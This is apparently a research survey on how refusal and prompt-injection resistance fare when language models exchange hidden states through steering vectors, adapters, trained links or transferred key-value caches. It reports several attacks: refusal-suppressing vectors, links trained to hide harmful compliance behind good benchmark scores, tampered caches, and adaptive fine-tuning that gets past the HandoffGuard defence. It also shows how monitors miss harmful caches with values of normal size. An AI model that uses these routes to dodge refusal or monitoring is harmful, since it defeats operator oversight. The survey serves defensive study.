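Direct matching has worked fairly well between language models of the same family. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used ordinary web text to fit affine maps between a smaller and a larger model in three families, then measured how well the stitched models predicted the next token. With GPT-2, starting in the small model and finishing in the medium one gave a loss of 3.08, almost the same as the small model alone (3.07) and worse than the medium one (2.77). With Gemma 2, going from the 2B model to the 9B one gave a loss of 3.28, worse than the 2B model (2.52) or the 9B model (2.36) alone. A loss of 2.36 corresponds to choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens, and 3.28 to about 27. So the map preserves much of the information in a hidden state, but far from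 all of it.

Individual directions can survive the map even when the full state does not. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. Since

$$T(h+v) - T(h) = Wv,$$

adding $v$ in the first model corresponds to adding $Wv$ in the second. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that make Gemma 2 2B answer in a particular language, carried them over to the 9B model and compared them with vectors computed there directly. The table shows the percentage of 163 prompts that the 9B model answered in the intended language, for a selection of languages.

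| Language | Vector from the 9B model | Vector carried over from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 |
| French | 9 | 69 |

Transfer worked better for languages that are common in web text, which was used to fit the map. A model's own vector is not always the best one available, since the transferred vector did far better for French.

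A probe trained on the hidden states of the smallest Pythia model also worked on the next larger one without retraining, with similar accuracy on average across eight classification tasks. Probes that used only a few selected features did worse on programming code and language identification unless the researchers retrained them.

Steering the chat versions of Gemma 2 to follow formatting instructions gave weaker results. Chen and colleagues suspect that the chat template's markers caused this. They computed the steering vectors at the last token of the prompt, after these markers, which never appeared in the web text used to fit the map. The same problem could affect refusal, because Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction at such markers.

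In a small test, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025, *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*) transferred a vector that suppresses refusal between models. They computed the vector in one Gemma 2 model, used an affine map to transfer it to another, and gave the steered model harmful requests. The transferred vector had about the same effect as one computed in the receiving model, both from 2B to 9B and from 9B to 2B. For chat models, they fitted the map partly on chat data, which may have helped with the template markers. But they judged only 15 answers at each steering strength, so they could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. They also note that Oozeer et al., in concurrent work, had mixed or negative results with affine maps.

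So an affine map between closely related models can preserve a direction that controls refusal. These tests don't establish that a model would refuse a harmful request whose content arrived through such a map, because the researchers selected the direction in advance and chose how strongly to add it. In ordinary use, the signal would already have to be in the hidden states and still be strong enough after mapping to trigger a refusal.

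### Giving an adapter features from the wrong encoder layer

An adapter learns to translate the output of one encoder layer. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, tested what happens to refusal when the features come from a different layer. In LLaVA-1.5, the adapter normally receives the output of the second-to-last layer of a 24-layer CLIP encoder. The researchers instead passed the output of each earlier layer through the same adapter to the unchanged language model. The pictures were harmless, such as a city skyline, and the harmful request was in the text.

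The table shows the average percentage of answers that Llama Guard classified as unsafe on three sets of requests, and the model's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures.

| Encoder layers used | Ten requests with ten pictures each | Held-out safety-test requests | AdvBench requests | Accuracy on picture questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 75.4 | 53.8 | 83.3 | 24.8 |
| 9 to 16 | 70.0 | 49.3 | 53.5 | 47.3 |
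| 17 to 24 | 48.5 | 48.6 | 51.2 | 74.1 |

The layers skipped here belong to the image encoder. All 32 layers of the language model still processed the visual tokens, and the harmful words were ordinary text. The weights of the encoder, adapter and language model stayed the same, so the change in the visual tokens must have caused any loss of refusal. This suggests that the visual tokens were unlike those the model saw in training, which is also how Bachu and colleagues explain the effect. This explanation fits the earlier finding that a meaningless picture can interfere with LLaVA's refusal of harmful text.

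The size of the effect is less clear. Features from the earliest layers sometimes led to incomplete or incoherent answers, which Llama Guard could misjudge. It marked as unsafe one answer that claimed an ability to make a bomb but gave no instructions. A separate model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, gave the answers from layers 1 to 8 the best scores on all three sets. The middle layers give a fairer comparison, but they were clearly worse than the late ones only on the set with ten different requests. However, the late group is a poor baseline because the adapter was trained on only one of its eight layers. In one example, the model refused a request with features from the usual layer and complied with features from layer 18.

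Bachu and colleagues also saw refusal vary with the encoder layer in LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision. In LLaVA-1.5, they then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to respond safely when it received features from a given layer. The average unsafe rate fell from 50.6 to 10.5 percent on the held-out requests and from 64.6 to 38.0 percent on the ten requests, with almost no loss of accuracy on picture questions. The training may have worked by making the vectors familiar to the model or by strengthening refusal more generally. A control using random vectors of the same length as the visual tokens would show whether any unfamiliar input weakens refusal or only some kinds do.

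### Links trained on mathematics

Developers often have several language models work on a task together. For example, one model might write a plan and another carry it out. The models normally exchange text. A link can save time by passing on the first model's hidden states instead, but *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer, 2026) found that this can weaken refusal.

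They tested three arrangements. In the two-agent system, Llama 3.2 3B plans and Qwen2.5 3B answers. In the chain, Gemma 3 1B plans, Llama 3.2 1B refines the plan and Qwen3 1.7B answers. In the mixture, two small expert models each send a message to Qwen3 8B, which writes the answer. Each message contains at most 80 vectors. The links are small networks, slightly more complex than an affine map, with 27 to 111 million trainable parameters per system.

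For a request $q$, the link $f_\theta$ turns the sender's hidden states $h_s(q)$ into soft tokens $z = f_\theta(h_s(q))$. Training adjusts only the link, to make the reference answer $y$ more likely:

$$\min_\theta \; -\log p(y \mid q, z) = \min_\theta \; -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid q, z, y_{<t})$$

The training data consisted of 1,904 mathematics examples and no harmful requests. Huzaifa and colleagues tested the systems on four sets of harmful requests. For three sets, the score is the percentage of requests that the system fulfilled, according to a classifier. For the fourth, a judge model grades how much help the answer gives, from 0 to 100. The table shows the average of the four scores and the accuracy on a standard mathematics test.

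| Arrangement | Harmful compliance, text | Harmful compliance, link | Mathematics, text | Mathematics, link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 4.4 | 31.1 | 51.5 | 65.3 |
| Chain | 3.2 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 59.5 |
| Mixture | 12.5 | 20.8 | 80.6 | 76.8 |

Compliance rose in every arrangement, but not on every set of requests. In the mixture, the graded score fell from 18.8 to 11.8, while the other three scores rose.

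Text messages may also make a system safer than its final model would be alone. In the two-agent system, the receiver scored 9.0 without any message from the planner and 4.4 with a text message. The planner has also had safety training, so it may write a refusal or a warning instead of a plan, which then becomes part of the receiver's prompt. Losing this benefit accounts for about 5 points of the increase from 4.4 to 31.1. The other 22 points are the amount by which the link made the receiver less safe than it was alone.

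For harmful requests, the probability that the receiver's first word began a refusal was 0.82 when it worked alone, 0.84 when it received the plan as text, and 0.29 with the trained link. Huzaifa and colleagues then forced the answer to start with particular words. Starting with "Sorry" reduced the compliance score from 31.1 to 1.6, "No" reduced it to 3.7, and "I" reduced it to 9.6. A five-token refusal phrase reduced it to zero.

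They conclude that the receiver can still refuse but is less likely to start. The results for "Sorry" and "No" are weak evidence for this, because even models without safety training tend to continue a refusal that has begun. The result for "I" is more informative, because an answer that starts with "I" can go on to help or to refuse, yet this one word brought compliance almost back to the level of the receiver alone.

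### The receiver also had the request as text

The receiver's prompt contained the soft tokens in place of the plan, followed by the user's request as ordinary text. The request passed through every layer, so the loss of refusal can't be due to the request bypassing the early layers, although it might be with a transferred key-value cache.

The soft tokens came before the words of the request, so those words could attend to them. The safety computation may therefore have run on states that the link had influenced.

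Mismatch alone does not explain the result either. A link with random, untrained weights presumably sends vectors that resemble text even less than a trained link's do. But with an untrained link, the receiver was more likely to start with a refusal (probability 0.94), and its compliance score of 8.5 was about the same as without a message. In this system, unfamiliar vectors weakened refusal only after training had shaped them. The LLaVA results suggest that unfamiliar visual tokens can weaken refusal without such training, so the outcome probably depends on which unfamiliar vectors a model receives.

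### Whether training rewards answering

Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that link training rewards the receiver for completing tasks but not for continuing to refuse. The training objective makes this plausible. Its first term, for $t = 1$, rewards the link for making the first token of a worked solution more likely. Since every training example calls for an answer, the link can reduce the loss by sending vectors that make the receiver more likely to start solving, whatever the request. It would then act partly as a learned prompt for answering. The comparison with the untrained link supports this account, because the same architecture preserved refusal before training and weakened it afterwards.

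A second comparison shows that the type of training also matters. Huzaifa and colleagues also trained links by reinforcement learning on harmless mathematics problems, starting from the same untrained links.

| Arrangement | Harmful compliance, trained on reference answers | Harmful compliance, reinforcement learning | Mathematics, trained on reference answers | Mathematics, reinforcement learning |
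|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 31.1 | 7.9 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| Chain | 31.7 | 19.6 | 59.5 | 68.7 |
| Mixture | 20.8 | 5.7 | 76.8 | 79.0 |

Reinforcement learning also rewards good answers, yet it damaged refusal much less and gave better results in mathematics, so rewarding good answers is not enough to explain the loss of refusal. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning compares several of the receiver's own answers to the same question, making the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Few models would refuse a mathematics problem, so the comparison would almost never involve a refusal, and training would put little pressure on the link to suppress refusals. Training on reference answers instead pushes the receiver to imitate the opening of someone else's solution, word by word, on every example.

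That explanation is an inference. A simpler possibility is that reinforcement learning changed the links less overall, leaving them closer to their untrained state, in which the receiver refused most often. Even with reinforcement learning, compliance in the chain was 19.6, compared with 3.2 for text, so harmless data and a better training method don't guarantee a safe link.

One further experiment would record the average message that the link sends for mathematics problems and give the receiver that message with every harmful request. If refusal fell just as much, the link would be acting as a general prompt to answer, and the planner's response to the particular request would hardly matter. A second experiment would measure refusal with a link fitted by direct matching, which doesn't train the link to imitate reference answers. Suitable links already exist, since Huzaifa and colleagues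 mention StateBridge, a 2026 method that calculates the map between two models analytically.

### Manipulated links and their repair

Someone who controls a link's training can weaken refusal much further without changing either model. Averaged over the three arrangements, links trained on harmless data had a compliance score of 27.9. Links trained to produce harmful answers reached 75.6, but mathematics accuracy fell from 67.2 to 30.7 percent, a drop a developer would probably notice. When only about a tenth of the training examples were harmful, the score was 58.2. Links trained with one reward for harmful compliance and another for good mathematics answers reached 76.9, and average mathematics accuracy rose to 71.0 percent.

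Ordinary performance tests would not expose such a link. In the mixture, the link trained with both rewards raised harmful compliance to 95.9, and the system answered mathematics and graduate-level science questions better than it did with the original link. An attacker also doesn't need to control the whole system. Changing only one of the mixture's two links gave a score of 80.3, compared with 81.6 for changing both in the same way.

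Retraining the links can also restore refusal. Huzaifa and colleagues kept all the models fixed and retrained the manipulated links, rewarding refusals of harmful requests and correct answers to mathematics problems. Over nine combinations of attack and arrangement, the average compliance score fell from 70.3 to 4.8, well below the score with the original harmless links. Average accuracy in mathematics was 67.4 percent, almost the same as with those links, while accuracy on the science questions was 33.6 percent, compared with 36.4.

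The average of 4.8 somewhat overstates the repair's success, because the harmful requests used for the repair came from AdvBench, one of the four test sets, and the judge that supplied part of the reward also graded another test set. HarmBench gives a better check because it uses separate requests and a different judge. Its average fell from 72.6 to 6.5 percent, with a highest value of 17.4 percent after repair, so the improvement extended beyond the training requests. But the tests of ordinary ability covered only mathematics and science, so they don't show whether the repaired links make a system refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, a common side effect of training for refusal.

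The receivers' weights never changed, so the repair confirms that they had kept the ability to refuse. It does not show that the original problem was a mismatch between the link's vectors and text. The new training rewarded refusal directly, so it may have taught the link to send a signal that encourages refusal of harmful requests, without making its vectors more like text. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, because the link needs its own safety training either way.

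All the models in these experiments were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The largest receiver, Qwen3 8B, had the smallest increase in compliance when a link replaced text, but it also had the highest score with text and received messages from two experts instead of one. The small increase may therefore be due to these differences as much as to the model's size. Larger models with more thorough safety training could be harder to push towards answering, but they could also be more sensitive to what a link sends.

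## Passing a whole key-value cache from one model to another

Unlike a model with a trained link, which still receives the user's request as ordinary text, a model that answers from a transferred cache never runs any of its layers on the words of the request. Refusal often weakens as a result, but it rarely disappears unless someone attacks the system.

### How the transfer works

Take a prompt of $n$ tokens, including the system prompt and the template markers. Baser and colleagues describe the transfer in three steps. The source model processes the first $n-1$ tokens and stores their keys and values at every layer. A map fitted in advance, called the mapper, converts these into the answering model's format. The answering model then processes token $n$, the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and starts to write. For one attention head in layer $l$, the output at that last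 position is

$$o^{l} = \sum_{p=1}^{n-1} a^{l}_{p}\,\hat{v}^{\,l}_{p} + a^{l}_{n}\,v^{l}_{n}$$

where $\hat{v}^{\,l}_{p}$ is the translated value at position $p$ and the attention weights $a$ depend on the translated keys. Everything the answering model can learn about the request therefore comes from the translated cache. The source model also supplies all but one of the template positions after the request, where Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction.

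The mapper can be very simple. At NVIDIA, Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, used a separate affine map for each attention head that stores keys and values. It predicts the answering model's keys $Y$ from the keys $X$ of the most informative source layers, and does the same for values. Models rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the mapper undoes this rotation first and applies the answering model's own rotation afterwards. To fit the map, they ran both models on 500 web texts of 1,024 tokens each and computed

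$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. From Qwen3 14B to Qwen3 32B, such maps can reproduce 79 percent of the variance in the keys and 65 percent in the values.

### Why operators want it

Many services switch models during a conversation. A small model might handle routine questions and pass a hard one to a larger model, which must then process the whole conversation before it can answer. For a conversation of about 32,000 tokens, Heo and colleagues measured 7.0 seconds for Qwen3 32B to process the text and 0.28 seconds for the mapper to translate the cache. The mapper was 2.7 to 25 times faster than processing the text, depending on the conversation's length and the direction of transfer.

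Those times leave out most of the work of moving a cache between servers. Qu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CacheBridge*, timed the complete hand-off in a real serving engine and found that with NVIDIA's linear mapper it took about 2.8 times as long as reprocessing 8,000 tokens. Their system uses a smaller mapper and overlaps translation with delivery. In a simulated customer-service workload, it cut the average wait for the first token by 30 to 98 percent, depending on the load, with similar success on the tasks.

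Accuracy also varies between model pairs. The answering model kept 73 to 98 percent of its usual accuracy in four of NVIDIA's six pairs, but only 42 to 44 percent in the other two, which were both pairs of Ministral models. Baser and colleagues repeated one of the failed transfers, traced the loss to the handling of the position rotation, and got much better results. The mapper in *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) also works between model families that divide text into different tokens.

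### Refusal without an attacker

Baser and colleagues tested transfers within three families: from Qwen3 14B to 32B, from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B, and from Ministral 3 8B to 14B. They used four mappers: NVIDIA's linear mapper, a small neural network trained for the same job, CacheBridge, and SwaT (from *Swarm Telepathy*). For each pair of models, they fitted each mapper once on web text and once on chat conversations, for 24 settings in total. Each system received 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, and a classifier judged the answers. When the answering models processed the requests themselves, they fulfilled 18.8 percent (Qwen), 30.0 percent (Llama) and 25.0 percent (Ministral). The table shows how many percentage points transfer added to or removed from these rates, without any attack.

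| Mapper and fitting data | Qwen3 | Llama 3 | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, web text | +1.7 | −15.8 | +10.0 |
| Linear, chat | +8.8 | −7.9 | +9.2 |
| CacheBridge, web text | +1.2 | −12.1 | +5.8 |
| CacheBridge, chat | +6.2 | +3.3 | +2.5 |
| Neural network, web text | +4.6 | −6.7 | +7.9 |
| Neural network, chat | +12.5 | +16.7 | +7.9 |
| SwaT, web text | −7.5 | +13.3 | +12.1 |
| SwaT, chat | +7.1 | +5.4 | +24.6 |

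The increase was statistically significant in 13 of the 24 settings. The largest increase was 24.6 points, but the average change over the whole table was an increase of 4.6 points. Llama became significantly safer in four settings, although only two of these improvements held up when the researchers sampled answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token. In those four settings, Llama refused 4.8 to 7.2 percent of safe requests that sound dangerous, compared with 6.8 percent normally, so it had not simply begun to refuse everything.

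A model can therefore refuse a request that none of its layers has processed. With the linear mapper fitted on web text, Qwen3 32B fulfilled about a fifth of the harmful requests, almost the same share as usual. Some of its other answers may have been failed attempts to help, because transfer also lowered its score on a mathematics test from 92.0 to 79.2 percent. But a model with that score is still quite capable of giving harmful answers, so most of the other answers were probably refusals.

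Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one raised compliance significantly in 15 of 24 settings. Transfer between model families did so in four of six, by up to 32.9 points. The largest increase came from transferring Qwen3 8B's cache to Llama 3.1 8B, which also lowered the mathematics score from 87.6 to 30.0 percent, so the transfer damaged much more than refusal.

Transferring caches makes it easier for users who can only send text to get past a model's refusals. When Baser and colleagues wrapped requests in a published role-play template, Qwen3 32B fulfilled 26.4 percent of them normally and 54.7 percent after transfer through the linear mapper. Passing the cache back and forth several times also weakened refusal of plain requests in 16 of the 24 settings. An attacker who controls the source model, the mapper or its fitting data can weaken refusal much further.

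### Instructions planted in a document

In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page or file that a model will process for a user. Meta-SecAlign-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to ignore such instructions. Baser and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B process a document containing a hidden instruction and passed the resulting cache to Meta-SecAlign, as when a main agent delegates reading to a cheaper one. The instruction was only to output a harmless fixed phrase.

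When Meta-SecAlign processed the documents itself, it followed the instruction in 0.4 percent of cases. With the four mappers fitted on web text, the rate rose to between 26.2 and 29.7 percent, and in the worst of the eight settings it was 44.2 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, which lacks Meta-SecAlign's special training, followed the instruction in 34.7 percent of cases. With one mapper the rate was only 1.9 percent, but mainly because the model often refused the user's whole task.

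Baser and colleagues then removed the mapper, since Meta-SecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and can use that model's cache directly. The ordinary Llama processed the prompt, and Meta-SecAlign wrote the answer. Meta-SecAlign followed 31.9 percent of the planted instructions and kept its normal accuracy on other tasks. Its protection evidently depends mostly on how it encodes the document rather than on how it writes the answer.

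### Mapping error, a weaker source or a lost signal

Refusal could weaken because the mapper distorts the cache, or because the source model encodes harmful requests in a way that makes compliance more likely. In either case, the answering model's last position might lose the signal that normally triggers refusal.

Mapping error is plausible because a linear fit minimises the average error over ordinary text. If the difference between harmful and harmless requests accounted for 1 percent of the variance in the keys and values, a mapper that lost this difference completely would fit only 1 percentage point worse. Heo and colleagues found that fit was a poor guide even to ordinary accuracy. Over 12 transfers, the accuracy that the answering model kept correlated at −0.20 with the fit of the keys, but at 0.57 with the similarity of the attention outputs.

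Other ways of altering a cache have comparable effects. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that storing a model's own cache at lower precision can abruptly weaken its safety behaviour in ways that don't show up in perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. But Ma, Gao and colleagues found in *When Efficiency Meets Safety* that compressing a cache can make some jailbreaks fail. Errors in a cache can evidently make a model either more or less safe, which fits the mixed results for Llama.

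Baser and colleagues argue that lost capability does not explain the weaker refusal, because mappers that reduced accuracy more did not raise compliance more. The correlation between the loss of accuracy in mathematics and the rise in compliance was −0.40. This is weak evidence against mapping error as the cause. A badly damaged model gives poor answers, which the classifier is less likely to count as harmful, so the correlation could be negative even if mapping errors do weaken refusal. The experiment without a mapper is much stronger evidence, but it covers only planted instructions.

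The source model's safety explains some of the pattern. The Qwen and Ministral sources complied with harmful requests 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the answering models did, and transfer raised compliance in 15 of those 16 settings. The Llama source complied 5 points less often, and transfer from it raised compliance in some settings and lowered it in others. But an average of the two models' tendencies could not produce some of the results. In seven settings compliance rose significantly above the source's own rate, and in one Llama setting it fell to 14.2 percent, well below the rate of either model.

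Another control shows that the cache does carry the source's tendency to comply. Baser and colleagues kept the mapper unchanged and replaced each source with a public version whose refusals had been removed. The answering models' compliance rose by 16 to 48 points more than it did with the ordinary source.

Loos and Eberle (2026) provide independent evidence in *KV-Cache Patching*, again without a mapper. They fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 narrow tasks, then exchanged caches between each fine-tuned model and its original. One task was to refuse every request, including harmless ones. When the original model answered from the fine-tuned model's cache, it mostly refused too. The fine-tuned model mostly stopped refusing when it answered from the original's cache. Skills such as extracting structured data generally depended on which model wrote the answer rather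 than on whose cache it used.

For many behaviours, the effect was concentrated at a few positions, especially in the system prompt and the template markers. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning stores the behaviour at positions that are identical in every training example. Transfer replaces the cache entries at nearly all of these positions with the source model's. However, learning to refuse everything is simpler than learning to refuse only harmful requests, and the fine-tuned models depended less on their caches after more intensive training. A large commercial model might therefore keep more of its refusal behaviour when it answers from another model's cache.

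To check whether the refusal signal was lost, Baser and colleagues measured activation along the refusal direction at the last prompt token, on a scale where harmful calibration requests averaged 1 and harmless ones averaged 0. Harmful test requests scored 0.71 or 0.72 when the models processed them directly, and between 0.20 and 0.41 when the models received caches from sources whose refusals had been removed. A cache can therefore suppress the signal, but these sources had been tampered with, and it is an inference that an ordinary source would have the same effect.

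The source's encoding is therefore enough to explain most of the effect for planted instructions. For harmful requests and ordinary sources, mapping error and the source's own tendencies probably both contribute. To separate them, one could add random errors as large as the mapper's to the answering model's own cache and count the refusals, since the source would have no influence on the result.

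### Correcting the cache before the answer

Baser and colleagues also propose a defence, HandoffGuard, that adjusts the translated cache before the answering model uses it. For the keys $k$ and values $v$ of each token at each layer, the correction is

$$[k; v] \leftarrow [k; v] + r\,U\,\mathrm{GELU}\big(D\,[k/\|k\|;\, v/\|v\|]\big)$$

The matrix $D$ reduces the keys and values to 64 numbers, GELU is a simple nonlinear function, $U$ expands the result to full size, and $r$ scales it to the size of the token's vectors. The correction is called low-rank because all its changes pass through those 64 numbers. For Ministral 3 14B, the correction has about 10 million parameters, compared with about a billion in the mapper. On long prompts, it adds 3.6 to 8.2 percent of the time the answering model would need to process the text, so most of the saving from transfer remains.

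Training makes the answering model's first 32 tokens match what it would have written if it had processed the prompt itself. The training data include harmful, harmless and borderline requests, with caches from both the ordinary source model and a source model without refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests fulfilled through the linear mapper.

| Answering model | No transfer | Ordinary source | Ordinary source, corrected | Source without refusals | Source without refusals, corrected |
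|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 25.0 | 35.0 | 20.4 | 57.1 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.8 | 20.4 | 16.7 | 60.4 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 | 14.2 | 19.6 | 51.7 | 26.7 |

With the tampered sources, the correction brought compliance to within 4.5 points of the rate without transfer. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by at most 1.8 points, and the models refused about as many safe requests as usual. For Llama with the ordinary source, the correction raised compliance, as expected from a method designed to move the model toward its normal behaviour rather than toward refusal.

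These tests used the same tampered sources as the training, so they don't show how well the correction works against others. The correction raised Llama's compliance with one group of jailbreak templates from 29.6 percent without transfer to between 45 and 62 percent. It reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 29.6 to 10.0 percent, but did so by making the model refuse more of the affected tasks.

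A stronger version of the correction, trained against perturbed inputs, pushed compliance below the normal rate but also caused many wrong refusals. Even this version failed when an attacker who knew its weights fine-tuned the source model to get around it, which raised compliance to between 73 and 88 percent. The refusal reading stayed high during this attack, so a strong refusal signal at the last token does not guarantee a refusal. Baser and colleagues conclude that operators must keep the correction's weights secret and still authenticate the source.

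### Checking that a cache is genuine

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) tries authentication among agents that run the same model, where no mapper is needed. Each agent had different evidence and sent a coordinator a short written statement and its full cache. On 7,405 questions that require combining facts, Qwen3-4B answered 45.0 percent exactly right with caches and 24.4 percent with text alone. On a smaller set of 65 questions, the figures were 33.8 and 23.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The caches for each question in the smaller set took up about 279 megabytes.

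An agent's written statement can look sound even when its cache is unrelated to it. When Brito and Baquero replaced part of one agent's cache with random values, accuracy on the 65 questions fell from 32.3 percent to zero. A verifier that checked only the statements missed many of the corrupted caches. A filter for unusually large values caught this attack every time, but it missed every cache optimised to do damage with values of normal size. Those caches reduced accuracy to 7.7 percent.

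They had more success with a cryptographic signature, a code computed from the cache, the written statement and the identities of the agent and session, using a secret key. In a replay of recorded runs, the check accepted all 774 genuine caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The replay used stored descriptions of the caches because the recordings did not contain the full caches. Separate tests on actual caches detected even a single changed value.

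A signature proves that a cache has not changed since the agent signed it. It does not protect against a dishonest agent that signs a harmful cache, or against the loss of refusal that Baser and colleagues found with honest sources. In a transfer between different models, the mapper rewrites the cache, so the operator would have to trust the mapper and sign the rewritten cache. Brito and Baquero measured only accuracy, so their results are not direct evidence about refusal.

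Caches can also go wrong by accident. *KVGuard* (2026) documents bugs in vLLM and another serving program, SGLang, that make a server read or write the wrong part of a cache. The server often keeps running but gives worse answers.

### Larger models and newer mappers

Baser and colleagues tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off. The models in each pair stored keys and values in matching formats. No one seems to have published refusal tests of cache transfer in a large commercial system, where safety training may be more thorough and the models may differ more from one another. The tests of repeated switching added no new text between transfers. In a real conversation, each model would write some text before the next transfer, and those tokens would pass through its own layers, which might restore some of its normal behaviour.

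Newer mappers may affect refusal differently because of their training. Kvedaras and Rasymas train theirs to make the answering model's predictions match those it makes from its own cache. KV-Lingo, a mapper described in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026), uses the same objective, but Baser and colleagues left it out because its code was not public. HandoffGuard's training is similar, so adding harmful requests to these mappers' training data might preserve refusal without a separate correction.

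In *BridgeKV* (2026), a large model processes the prompt and a small one answers. Training pushes the small model's predictions towards the large model's. If the training data included harmful requests, the small model might learn the large one's refusals, along with any weaknesses in them.

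## What a monitor of a continuous channel can detect

A service that screens conversations usually runs a text filter on what the user types and what the model writes. When part of a request is a picture, a recording or another model's hidden states, the input filter can check only the accompanying text. For example, "How do I make this?" looks harmless on its own, even if the attached photograph shows something dangerous.

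An operator can try to turn the input back into text. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding a speech recogniser to Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes in sound directly. On jailbreaks hidden in conversations between several speakers, the recogniser reduced the share of unsafe answers from 42.5 to 3.2 percent. On a second set of attacks it made almost no difference (12.6 percent before and 12.2 after), and on a third the share rose from 16.7 to 31.1 percent, possibly because a clean transcript made some requests easier to follow.

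Soft tokens sent over a link have no transcript, because the sender never produces its message as text. A transferred cache is computed from text that the source model processed, and an operator who controls that model can filter the text there.

### Unusual vectors, harmful meaning and willingness to comply

A monitor can look for vectors unlike those the channel normally carries, for harmful meaning, or for a change that makes the model more willing to comply. An input can have any one of these properties without the others. A photograph of a bomb has a harmful meaning but ordinary vectors, while a cache full of random numbers is unusual but means nothing. A blank image is neither unusual nor harmful, but in *VLM-Guard*'s tests it made LLaVA fulfil more harmful requests.

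Links trained only on mathematics are the hardest to monitor. In the two-agent system of Huzaifa and colleagues, such a link made refusals much less likely. A monitor that looks for unusual messages would find none, because the link's ordinary messages have this effect. If those messages act as a general prompt to answer, a monitor that looks for harmful meaning would also miss them. The operator would have to measure how the link changes the receiver's behaviour.

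### Checking the raw file

A separate guard model can examine an uploaded file before the main model receives it. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a guard model with 7 billion parameters that accepts text, images, video and audio. This model averaged 92.4 percent on tests of harmful prompts with images, compared with 76.1 percent for an earlier guard model for images and text and 47.4 percent for a general-purpose model. Its average across all types of input was 86.4 percent.

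Training a classifier on the output of an image encoder takes less compute. *VLMShield* (2026) does this with CLIP. The classifier missed none of the requests written inside pictures in one test set. It missed 0.7 to 1.6 percent of openly malicious requests and 2.1 percent of a set of attacks that make nearly invisible changes to the image.

Both methods assess what the file contains, which may differ from what it does to a particular model. A photograph of the Eiffel Tower with small optimised changes will probably still look like the Eiffel Tower to a guard with a different encoder. In many published attacks, the harmful request was in the typed text, so a guard that examines the text and picture together still has a good chance of catching it.

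### Measuring the incoming vectors

Once the encoder and adapter have run, a monitor can check whether the vectors look normal for the channel. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the vectors from many harmless inputs. A standard measure of how unusual a new vector $p$ is, the Mahalanobis distance, is

$$D(p) = \sqrt{(p-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(p-\mu)}$$

A deviation counts for more in directions where normal vectors hardly vary. The harmless inputs that define what is normal must come from the same channel that the monitor checks. Visual tokens usually have much larger norms than text vectors, so a norm limit chosen for text would flag nearly every picture.

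Testing every vector separately also multiplies the false alarms. If the test wrongly flags 1 percent of tokens, and the errors are independent, it will flag at least one of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens in 99.7 percent of harmless pictures. To flag only 1 percent of harmless pictures, it could wrongly flag at most one token in 57,000.

Such a test can catch faulty software and crude tampering, but it is much weaker against harmful vectors of normal size. When Brito and Baquero repeated their test of such caches on 100 other questions, exact answers fell from 47 to 16 percent, and the filter for large values again caught none. Distance from ordinary word embeddings is also a poor guide to a vector's effect, since some successful attack vectors are almost identical to those embeddings.

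If a service accepts prompt embeddings only as another way of sending text, the server can apply a stricter check. Every vector should equal a row of the embedding matrix, apart from rounding. The server can reject anything else and run its text filter on the recovered words. This gives up the privacy that NVIDIA advertises for the feature, but it stops an attacker from using vectors that lie between words. The check won't work for callers who legitimately send image encoder output.

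### Translating states into language

A monitor could also look up the text states nearest to each incoming vector and pass the matching words to a text filter. LatentLens can do this lookup for images. Krojer and colleagues report that the search takes about 29 milliseconds per image and that a reduced index of about 250 megabytes worked nearly as well as the full one. From the matching words, the filter can detect drugs or a weapon in a picture, but it will miss a danger that comes only from combining harmless things.

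Natural language autoencoders produce whole explanations instead of lists of words. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes the method, one language model turns a hidden state $h$ into a text $z$, and a second tries to rebuild the state from the text alone. Training minimises the average error

$$\big\| h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \big\|_2^2$$

where AR is the second model. A text that omits something important makes the state harder to rebuild, so training rewards informative explanations. It doesn't reward accuracy directly. In tests on three of Anthropic's Claude models, the explanations were readable and informative, but they also made false claims about the input, at a rate that did not fall with training.

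*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that standard training made explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Its alternative method rewards an explanation for describing the range of states that would fit it. This kept most of the usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims and allowed several layers and positions to be combined. Their tests included catching a model that had silently fabricated something. Every test score improved early in training, but some fell with longer training.

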